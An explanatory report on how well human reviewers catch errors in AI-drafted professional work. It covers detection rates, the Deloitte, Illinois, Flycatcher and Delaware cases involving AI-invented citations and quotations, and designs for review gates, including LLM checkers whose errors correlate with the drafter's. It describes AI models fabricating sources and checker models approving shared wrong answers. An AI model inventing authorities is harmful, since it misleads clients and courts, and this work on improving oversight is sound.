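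Professionals can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both might draw on the same features of the image. As a result, the AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. A radiologist who trusts AI too little on one scan can still trust it too much on another, because rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice both come from failing to tell the two apart.

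Working conditions also affect what reviewers catch. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether doctors were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that setting, but weaker evidence about a review gate, where the machine has already written the whole document and the reviewer can approve it with one click.

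### Rare errors

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the classic study of this prevalence effect. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

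If the same thing happens with text, reviewers will become less effective as the model becomes more accurate. Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound. But faulty drafts were far from rare in their study, at 22%, and they did not vary that share, so their results cannot show a prevalence effect. In a clinic where only 1% of drafts are faulty, physicians might catch less than a third of them, but that is an extrapolation.

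The results from luggage searches may not carry over to letters. A volunteer in a visual search experiment spends a few seconds deciding whether an image contains a tool, whereas a solicitor can spend twenty minutes on a letter, follow a written procedure and look up every authority. If she does look up every authority, the rarity of fake ones should hardly matter, because the database returns the same result however common fakes are. Rarity is more likely to matter when she relies on noticing anything odd as she reads, or when she stops looking up authorities because she hasn't seen a fake one in months.

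### Omissions

A reviewer can question a false sentence in the draft, but to notice an omission she has to know what should be there. The client's file, a checklist or her own expertise can tell her, but the draft draws her attention to the points it contains. For example, if a fluent reply treats a child's vomiting as a stomach bug, the reviewer may read the parent's message that way too. Medical Economics mentions functional fixedness among the possible explanations for the misses in Biro and colleagues' study. Here the term means failing to see other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible.

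The study doesn't prove that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Five physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven dealt with any of the other errors, including the misspelled drug. With 20 participants, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The main reason to treat omissions separately is that they take more work to check for. A reviewer can check 30 sentences with 30 comparisons against the file, but has to go through the whole file, possibly hundreds of pages, to rule out an omission.

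Evidence from American courts suggests that unaided reviewers lose accuracy when they must search documents extensively. In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, but someone must still confirm that the filings meet each legal requirement. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that recommends a finding on each requirement and quotes the supporting documents. It helped most with requirements that needed an extensive search, where it reduced errors by up to 62% compared with users working alone. Those users were reviewing court filings rather than AI drafts, but checking whether something is missing from a long file is a similar task in both cases.

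### Claims that the reviewer cannot check

Even an attentive reviewer cannot check some claims. The evidence may be missing from the file, as when an AI scribe recorded an inaudible answer about allergies as an aspirin allergy. The source may exist only in a database she does not subscribe to, an obstacle that Liu and colleagues note for litigants and citation-checking software. Or the claim may be outside her field, such as a point of tax law in a letter that a property solicitor approves.

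*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) is an interview study of American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. Some of them found misleading case summaries harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. In his example, the tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that accepts the defence under certain conditions, but the case does not say that. The reviewer can discover the error only by reading the judgment and understanding it well enough to notice what it leaves undecided.

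People seem to defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users were more likely to accept an AI's output when it was hard to corroborate, and other work in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with wrong output. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

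A firm gains most from an AI draft when the subject is unfamiliar or the research would take a long time, but those are also the situations in which its reviewer is least able to verify the result. Sending the draft to a more senior person helps only if that person knows the subject. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

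### What reviewers catch well

Reviewers seem to do best with errors that conflict with something they already know or can quickly look up. A public defender in the same interviews asked ChatGPT for a provision of the Washington State code, recognised that the first answer was wrong and got the right one after some "babysitting". A search of a legal database usually reveals invented cases too, if the reviewer runs one and compares the case's name as well as its number.

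Reviewers also have information that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information about the patient, although AI predictions alone produced no average gain. Similarly, a shopkeeper's solicitor may remember that the landlord agreed by email last year to vary the lease. A letter based on the original lease will then look wrong to her at once, but a drafting system cannot take account of the email unless someone provides it.

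This account of reviewers' strengths relies more on interviews and reasoning than on measured detection rates, and the misspelled medication is a reason for caution about it. A doctor can check a drug name in seconds, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians left the error in place. Reviewers can miss even easily checked errors if nothing prompts them to check.

### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

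The detection rate covers only faulty drafts. A reviewer who rejected every draft would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless, so it also matters how often she stops sound drafts. Psychologists call stopping a faulty draft a hit and stopping a sound one a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts she stops.

Both rates depend on her threshold, meaning how much doubt she needs before she stops a draft. If a faint doubt is enough, she catches more errors and also holds up more good letters. If she needs to be nearly certain, she holds up few good letters and releases more bad ones. Her ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones is a separate quantity. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, researchers calculate it as

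**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with 70% hits and 2% false alarms has a d′ of 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.6. The table shows what the same reviewer would do with 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, at three different thresholds. The figures are illustrative.

| Doubt needed to stop a draft | Faulty drafts stopped (of 50) | Sound drafts stopped (of 950) | Faulty drafts released |
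|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 45 | 93 | 5 |
| Moderate | 35 | 19 | 15 |
| Strong | 20 | 2 | 30 |

The reviewer's knowledge and eyesight are the same in every row. A firm that tells reviewers to be more careful may move them from the middle row to the top one, adding ten catches but also 74 false alarms. Better sources or more expertise can raise d′ itself, so that a reviewer catches more errors without holding up more sound letters.

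Software also involves a trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested programs that look for false citations, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. Their best reported system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the false citations. Its F1 score, which combines this hit rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pool of citations, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. With that many false alarms, a lawyer might begin to ignore the warnings.

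The threshold also explains why rare errors could lower a detection rate even when the reviewer is neither lazy nor tired. Suppose that she wants to minimise the total cost of her mistakes. She should stop a draft when

**odds that it is faulty > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss**

If 5% of drafts are faulty, the odds that a draft is faulty are 1 to 19 before the reviewer reads it. If a better model reduces the share to 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. If missed errors and false alarms matter as much as before, the evidence of a fault now has to be about five times as strong to justify stopping a draft. Under the standard model, a reviewer who began by catching 70% of faulty drafts and wrongly stopping 2% of sound ones would move to catching about 45% and wrongly stopping about 0.35%. This would be a sensible response to better drafts, but she would miss more than half of the remaining faulty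 ones.

No experiment has confirmed that lawyers or doctors adjust in this way when they review AI text. The calculation also assumes that reviewers know how often the drafts are wrong. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy after a session in which more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which suggests that many reviewers do not know.

### When a better model has a less effective reviewer

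Clients can be safer even when a falling detection rate makes the review gate look as though it is failing. In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 drafts were faulty and the reviewers caught 70% of those, leaving a residual error of 1.5%. Suppose the firm then adopts a new model and only 1% of drafts are faulty, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch 40% of them. They stop four of the ten faulty drafts and release six, so residual error falls to 0.6%.

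| | Faulty drafts | Caught | Released with an error | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 35 (70%) | 15 | 1.5% |
| New model | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 | 0.6% |

In this example, the share of errors that get past the reviewers has doubled from 30% to 60%, but clients receive six faulty letters instead of 15. The new model produces only ten faulty letters, so clients would receive fewer than before even if the reviewers caught nothing. The reviewers now stop four faulty letters instead of 35, while spending roughly the same number of hours reading.

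Six faulty letters could still do more harm than 15 if the new model eliminated misspelled names but not missing warnings. If the new model had reduced the faulty share only to 3%, and detection had still fallen to 40%, the firm would have released 18 faulty letters, three more than before the upgrade.

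## Why have reviewed documents still gone out with invented material?

Review can fail because the reviewer misses an error or because nobody checks the document. If nobody checks, the released documents have the same error rate as the drafts, however many people appear to have approved them. Firms need better checks when reviewers miss errors, but if reviewers are skipping the check, the firm needs a way to block release until they do it.

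Clients usually can't tell which of these has happened, because the finished document looks the same either way. The difference shows when a judge or a government department makes the people involved explain what they did. That happened in several cases in 2025 and 2026, although the explanations were sometimes incomplete or untrue.

### Deloitte: a review that caught some of the errors

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found many errors in the report. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer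 the same day, according to *Urgent response requested* (2025), a set of emails and letters that the department later released.

The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five pages and the other on a sixth. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, although she has written a real book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. The journalist could not find an article that the report attributed to Carolyn Adams. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte cited it to support a point about modular software design, but according to the journalist, the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

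Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its team had used generative AI for what Deloitte described as publishing tasks. The team used it to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case, and to complete and format the citations using a list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Completing a partial citation, unlike formatting a complete one, requires supplying facts.

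Deloitte also says in the letter that everyone on the team had received training that covered the importance of checking AI output against source materials. It says a quality review corrected some errors before the team used the output, but missed others. Deloitte did not say who the reviewers were, whether they opened the sources or what they thought they were checking. They may have checked only the format of the citations, but that is a guess.

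If Deloitte's account is right, its review before release caught some of the AI's errors and missed others. No other firm in these cases says this of its review. A search of a library catalogue for Crawford's book should have found nothing, so the reviewers probably did not look up every source. The case is therefore evidence that a general quality review can miss invented references, but not that a reviewer who checks each reference will miss them.

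The department had little reason to look for invented references. It had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that her department knew the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations and had never mentioned AI as the cause. On 8 September she asked for a refund of the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

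### Illinois: each lawyer relied on another

Goldberg Segalla, a law firm with about 440 lawyers, cited a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, in a motion for the Chicago Housing Authority. The motion challenged a Chicago jury's January 2025 verdict, which awarded $24 million to the families of two children who suffered brain damage from lead paint in one of the authority's apartments. *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), a sanctions order by Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County, describes how the citation got past the firm's partners.

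Danielle Malaty, a partner, researched and drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT and did not read the cases it produced. She told the judge that she knew about hallucinations but had not understood that ChatGPT could invent a case's name and publication details. She also knew that three other partners would review her work before the firm filed it, which she described as several layers of review.

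Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, was the last of the three. He gave the draft a "final look-through" for typing errors and for facts from the six-week trial, and sent it to the client for comments. He did not think that he or anyone else at the firm expected him to check more than 58 cases. He relied on William O'Connell, a leader of the firm's appellate group, for the law. Malaty had sent her drafts to the third partner, Daniel Woods. The order does not record what O'Connell or Woods checked, but Malaty and Mason both said they knew of no discussion of *Mack* before the other side questioned it.

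Malaty relied on the partners who handled the document after her, while Mason relied on the lawyers who had already worked on it. According to the firm's own lawyers, colleagues sent finished court papers to Mason's assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature, so a document could carry his signature even if he had not stopped to approve it.

Mason also said he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm had banned AI. But by the firm's dates, a new policy had replaced the ban on 12 March 2025, five days before the firm filed the motion. The new policy allowed lawyers to use AI if they reviewed the output meticulously. A ban can make a reviewer less suspicious without stopping anyone from using AI. Malaty had been using ChatGPT on the case since January, when the ban was still in force.

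Even someone who was not checking every citation had reason to look at *Mack*. It supposedly allowed evidence that the children could have absorbed lead from other sources, the point Mason had repeatedly lost at trial. The motion called it a "Supreme Court" decision but cited the reports of a lower court, the Illinois Appellate Court. Mason argued that he could not be expected to read every case. Cushing considered this argument but held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading *Mack*.

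The opposing lawyer found the error and wrote in his May 2025 response to the motion that *Mack* appeared to have been invented. He later spent 59.5 hours uncovering the firm's other errors and seeking sanctions. In December, Cushing ordered Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000, which together equal $1,000 for each of those hours. Cushing did not fine Malaty, because the Illinois rule applies to the lawyer who signs, and he advised that whoever did the work or actively supervised it should sign.

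This is better evidence that nobody checked the citations than that a reviewer checked them and missed the errors. Mason did say that he had reviewed the facts. If so, his review failed, because Cushing found that the motion repeatedly misrepresented what the opposing lawyers had said at trial and that the transcripts readily disproved its account.

AI may not have caused all the errors. The firm attributed only two invented cases to Malaty's use of AI and gave no such explanation for the false quotations and misdescribed decisions elsewhere in its filings.

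### Flycatcher: three AI checks and no personal one

Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practises alone, represented a company called Affable Avenue in a trademark dispute in New York. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. Judge Failla described Feldman's account of his checks in an opinion of 5 February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

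Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features. He then put the brief through Paxton AI to check the citations, and through AI once more after that. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered free access to the main legal databases, but he said he had not had time to go.

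He also suggested that the automated checks had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she found this part of his account incoherent and did not believe it. The case illustrates a risk in letting software edit citations during a check, because a lawyer who accepts the changes without reading them is left with another unchecked draft. It is not a test of vLex or Paxton AI, since nobody independently established what each program received or returned.

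No qualified person had checked the brief, so expert review never took place, whatever the software did. Feldman was both the author and the only reviewer, and no colleague checked his draft before it reached the court.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the same lawsuit, emailed Feldman about the errors two days after the filing. Feldman twice asked MacMull to check a replacement draft. MacMull refused. When Feldman did not alert the court, MacMull did so himself.

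Failla then ordered Feldman to explain the errors. His response contained a quotation that he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision about lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Failla found that it came from an article about the risks of ChatGPT on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Illinois case. In August, Feldman submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent decision. He claimed to have listed every case in that brief in a spreadsheet and downloaded each one, but Failla concluded that he had used AI to produce the citation and had not verified it.

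His testimony is a reason to treat any reviewer's account of a review with caution, including those from Deloitte and Mason. People asked to explain a failure have an incentive to describe a more careful process than the one they followed. A spreadsheet with the date of each check and a copy of each decision would be much better evidence than a lawyer's recollection of making that spreadsheet.

Failla struck out the filings and entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the client lost without a ruling on whether its defence was sound. Its remaining remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

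Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a second decision, on 9 October 2026, in which Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the fake citations. Feldman argued that the lawyer's investigation had been unnecessary. Failla disagreed, because courts depend on lawyers to point out each other's false citations, but she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman had limited means.

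### Corrections that left errors in place

Once someone has found an invented source, the firm can check the document again, knowing what kind of error to look for. Even so, some firms corrected only the errors the critic had pointed out, and one lawyer failed to correct even those.

In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware case filed a brief containing invented quotations and false descriptions of court decisions. The opposing lawyers pointed out the problem on 27 January, and a corrected brief followed the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Will's order of 1 July in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), the correction deleted the quotation marks around the invented statements of law but kept the statements.

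The corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that company fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with the company's. The decision does not say this; it concerned the use of company money for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to notice, because a reader could no longer catch it by searching the decision for the exact words. The signing lawyer then told the court that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

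Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the lawyer, a senior partner, had used an AI tool to draft and condense arguments and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the commentator Markus Brinsa adds that the partner did not recheck the citations after their review. If the junior lawyer and paralegal did compare the citations with the decisions, their check failed even though they carried it out.

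The partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. On 13 November, Will fined him $2,500 but did not sanction the firm (see also Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*), because of its policy and training. The court's leniency reflected the firm's reasonable efforts to prevent errors and is not evidence that the policy made a citation check effective.

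In the Illinois case, Mason had 58 days between the discovery of *Mack* and a hearing in July 2025, where he told the judge three times that only one case was at issue. The opposing lawyer then identified 14 places in the same motion where Goldberg Segalla had cited cases for points they did not support. In one, the firm claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction in excessive damages, but the court had refused to reduce a $12 million award. An earlier motion cited another non-existent case.

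According to the Circuit Court of Cook County, any lawyer who had read the cases would have seen that the statements were false. Judge Cushing considered the lawyers' conduct after the false statements were discovered more serious than the original filing, and he struck two sections of the motion, including its challenge to the size of the damages.

Deloitte sent the department its first corrected version on 26 September 2025, after the firm's Chief Risk Officer directed what Deloitte called a comprehensive independent review. Besides correcting references, the review found errors in the summary of the Federal Court case. Press reports said this summary had included an invented quotation from the judgment. Deloitte also edited the report's wording and added a description of the AI tool that the department had approved for analysing code. It did not list disclosure of the tools that had completed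 the citations among its changes.

Deloitte maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. That is possible, since its conclusions about computer code need not depend on a legal textbook. But if an invented source was the only support for an argument in the report, replacing the footnote would not be enough. Someone would have to find a real source that supports the argument or change the argument.

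The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the September version on its website as making a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, but did not mention the rewritten case summary. It replaced that version on 3 February 2026. In the notice in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), the department said only that the update addresses "identified corrections". It did not list them, so the notice does not show whether the September review had missed more invented material or the later changes were minor.

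### How many such cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Vaquill (2026), a company blog, reports that the list contained 2,184 cases when Charlotin updated it on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The total is close to the tracker total that Demir cites.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* had listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, so the list grew by half in less than five months. Some of that growth may come from older decisions, because Charlotin adds cases as he or his readers find them. The increase therefore does not measure how many new errors occurred in those months or show that lawyers' checks were getting worse.

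An error normally enters the database only if someone notices it and a court both finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material and discusses the matter in more than a passing reference. Charlotin must then learn of the decision. He also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it.

This selection leaves out errors that reviewers caught before filing, errors that nobody noticed, and many that a lawyer quietly corrected before a judge commented. It also leaves out Deloitte's report, because no court was involved. The database therefore can't provide a detection rate. It can't provide an error rate either, because it doesn't count all the AI-assisted documents that lawyers filed.

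Some of the cases in the database provide no evidence about professional review because they involve people who represented themselves and had no licensed reviewer. Even when a lawyer was involved, the entry may not show whether anyone checked the document. Distinguishing skipped reviews from failed ones would require an account of what checking was done, like those in the Illinois and Flycatcher decisions, preferably supported by records.

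The database probably also overstates the share of errors that are invented cases. An opponent can search for an invented case in minutes and show the judge that it does not exist, whereas misdescribed cases and omissions take more work to expose.

Court filings also receive unusual scrutiny, since an opposing lawyer has the skill and a reason to check them. Opponents found the errors in Illinois and Delaware, and a co-defendant's lawyer found those in Flycatcher. Deloitte's report was public, so an academic who knew the field could read it. The shopkeeper's letter about her lease has no such reader. If it cited an invented decision and her solicitor missed it, she might give notice on the wrong date without anyone tracing the mistake to the letter.

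## How can a gate be designed to catch more, and what does it cost?

In the Illinois case, one partner checked a motion for typing errors and trial facts and assumed that his colleagues had checked the law. A single approval makes this mistake easy because it doesn't show what the reviewer checked. A firm can divide the approval into separate checks and keep the document locked until a named person has completed each one.

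### Five checks instead of one approval

Before the shopkeeper's letter goes out, the system could require answers to five questions:

1. Does each cited source exist?
2. Does the source say what the letter claims?
3. Does the client's file support each fact?
4. What has the letter left out?
5. Is the advice sound?

A database search answers only the first question. To check for omissions, the solicitor can start from the file or from a standard list of points that advice on a break clause should cover. Whether the advice is sound may depend on something that is in neither the letter nor the file, such as how likely the landlord is to dispute the notice.

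Five tick boxes are as easy to click as one approval button, so the system could also require her to mark the passage she relied on for each check. Software can do some of this work for her:

| Check | What software can do | What the expert still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up every citation | Investigate the warnings |
| The source says what the draft claims | Flag obvious mismatches | Read the passage |
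| The file supports each fact | Show the likely passage beside each statement | Decide whether the passage is enough |
| Nothing material is missing | Compare the draft with a checklist or the file | Decide what is material, and think of points nobody listed |
| The judgement is sound | Apply fixed rules and repeat calculations | Weigh everything the rules don't settle |

The evidence for dividing the approval comes from failures like the one in Illinois and from studies of the individual checks, not from a trial that compared a divided gate with a single approval.

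### What software can check

Software is most reliable at checking whether a source exists, because it can compare a name and number with a database record. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) considers database lookups largely sufficient to catch invented cases. But the program must consult a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 language models without access to outside sources, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing case citations.

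Lookups can still produce many false warnings. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checking tools on 104 academic references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught the most, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The tools misread PDFs, and their databases had gaps and incomplete records. The references came from only three documents, and a legal tool might do better because citations to court decisions are more regular.

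Checking what a source says is harder. Verma altered real citations from American court opinions and briefs, then gave 14 model set-ups the passage and the text of the cited source. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when he had replaced the case with an unrelated one, but 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs when he had changed only the page number. They often accepted a page because it covered the right topic, even though it did not support the claim.

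A wrong page number can be harmless if the case supports the claim on another page. But a model that accepts a case as support because it covers the same topic could also miss a more serious error, such as the one in the defamation brief, which cited a real decision for a rule that the decision did not contain.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, obtained much better results on a different test. The best models sorted 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court into supported, refuted and not found with 97% accuracy. However, models were worse at detecting missing support than direct contradiction, and they sometimes marked unsupported claims as supported even when given the full opinion. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on the kinds of false claims in its test.

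Catching more citation errors means more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, three of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-4o would catch about two of the three and wrongly flag about 20 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about one and wrongly flag about two. Telling the models to check that the cited page supports the claim raised the catch rate on opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points but also increased false alarms. An American lawyer who has to read every cited case anyway can use the warnings to decide which cases to read most closely.

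### Linking each claim to its source

Software can also help by splitting a draft into separate statements and showing the supporting passage beside each one. The reviewer then doesn't have to search for the passages, and she can easily see which statements have none. The best available test suggests that such links make people more suspicious but don't lead them to change more of the text.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written drafts on four Mars exploration papers, with a chatbot to answer their questions. For one draft, the chatbot's answers had ordinary source citations. For the other, the PaperTrail tool matched each claim in the answers to evidence in the papers and listed relevant claims they had left out. With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they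 kept about as much of the draft as before. They also rated PaperTrail less usable.

The experiment didn't count the errors the researchers removed, so it gives no detection rate. The links were attached to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft, and the researchers had a target of 20 minutes per task. A solicitor might use links more if they were in a letter she was about to sign.

The choice of passage matters too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an eight-person user study in which participants often went back to keyword search when the passages beside an answer were missing or inadequate. One complained that a passage looked like a search result and did not explain the answer. But replacing the passage with the model's own explanation could be worse. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on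 AI answers, right or wrong, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

A reviewer who reads the draft first may let it shape how she reads the file, as the doctors may have done with the child's vomiting. To avoid this, the system can hide the draft until she has recorded her own view. The solicitor could read the lease and note the notice period, the conditions for using the break clause and any later agreement with the landlord, without writing a whole letter. If the draft omits one of these points, she will see the omission when she compares it with her notes.

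Experts who assess a case before seeing the AI's suggestion can still abandon a correct view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, used this order and reports a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. Time pressure appeared to move the experts further towards the AI's answer.

It is also unclear how much the order matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they received the AI's opinion first or second. The trial is evidence that AI can help in either order, but it doesn't show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

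### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

A firm could plant errors in its own drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their experiment with doctors, and keep doing so as part of ordinary work. The system would have to restore the correct text before release, whatever the reviewer decided.

The planted errors should resemble the ones the drafting system makes. A law firm could use Verma's simple method of altering citations by replacing a case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case from the same document, or changing only the page. He also tried using language models to write the errors, but they often changed text belonging to other citations or introduced unrelated defects. To test for omissions, a firm could delete a material warning from an approved letter.

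Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63–76%. A firm that wants a separate, equally precise rate for omissions needs to plant about as many omissions.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people more often miss things they rarely see. No published trial appears to have tested this method as a routine control on professional drafts, so the extra alertness is a hypothesis. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, which would lead the firm to overestimate how many real errors they catch.

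### Adding a second reviewer

A second person can catch errors that the first one missed. The combined detection rate is

**1 − (share the first reviewer misses × share of those misses that the second also misses)**

If two reviewers each catch 60% of faulty drafts and their misses are independent, the second misses 40% of what the first missed. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, they miss 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% and catch 68%. The table applies both cases to 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty.

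| | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first reviewer | 30 | 30 |
| Caught only by the second | 12 | 4 |
| Released with an error | 8 | 16 |
| Combined detection rate | 84% | 68% |

The second reviewer catches 30 drafts in both columns, so her individual detection rate is the same. But 12 of those drafts are new catches if the two reviewers' misses are independent, and only four are if the misses are mostly shared. Testing each reviewer separately therefore won't show how much the second adds. The firm has to give both of them the same planted errors and compare which ones they miss.

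Two reviewers may miss the same errors because some errors are hard to spot, or because they had the same training and lack the same document. The second may also check less carefully if she knows that a colleague has approved the draft. Hiding the first verdict removes only this last cause. It doesn't stop the first reviewer from relying on the second, as the partner who drafted the Illinois motion relied on the partners who reviewed it after her.

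A second reviewer might catch more if the firm gives her a different job from the first reviewer's. One could check the letter against its sources while the other starts from the client's file and looks for omissions. This design is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI-drafted professional work.

At 20 minutes per letter, a second review of 1,000 letters takes about 333 hours. That is 28 hours for each extra faulty letter caught if the reviewers' misses are independent, and 83 hours if the second reviewer catches only four more. A second review also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently stops 2% of the 950 sound letters, the pair stops about 38 instead of 19.

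### Using a second model as a checker

A second model costs much less than a second solicitor, but it may make the same mistakes as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

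Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A checker like this may approve the statements that most need correction.

More recent models have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

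**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so they were worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges.

Kohli (2026) found a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, on a task closer to checking a citation. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen, and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so these are not error rates for legal work.

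It is only partly clear why models make the same errors. Developers train them on much of the same text and adjust them afterwards with similar methods, so they may acquire the same misconceptions. Some questions are also harder for every model, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the leading models shared so many errors. Training three small models further with one common method did not reproduce the effect.

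Choosing more varied models can increase a panel's effective size, but the panel may be less accurate than a few leading models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, its effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

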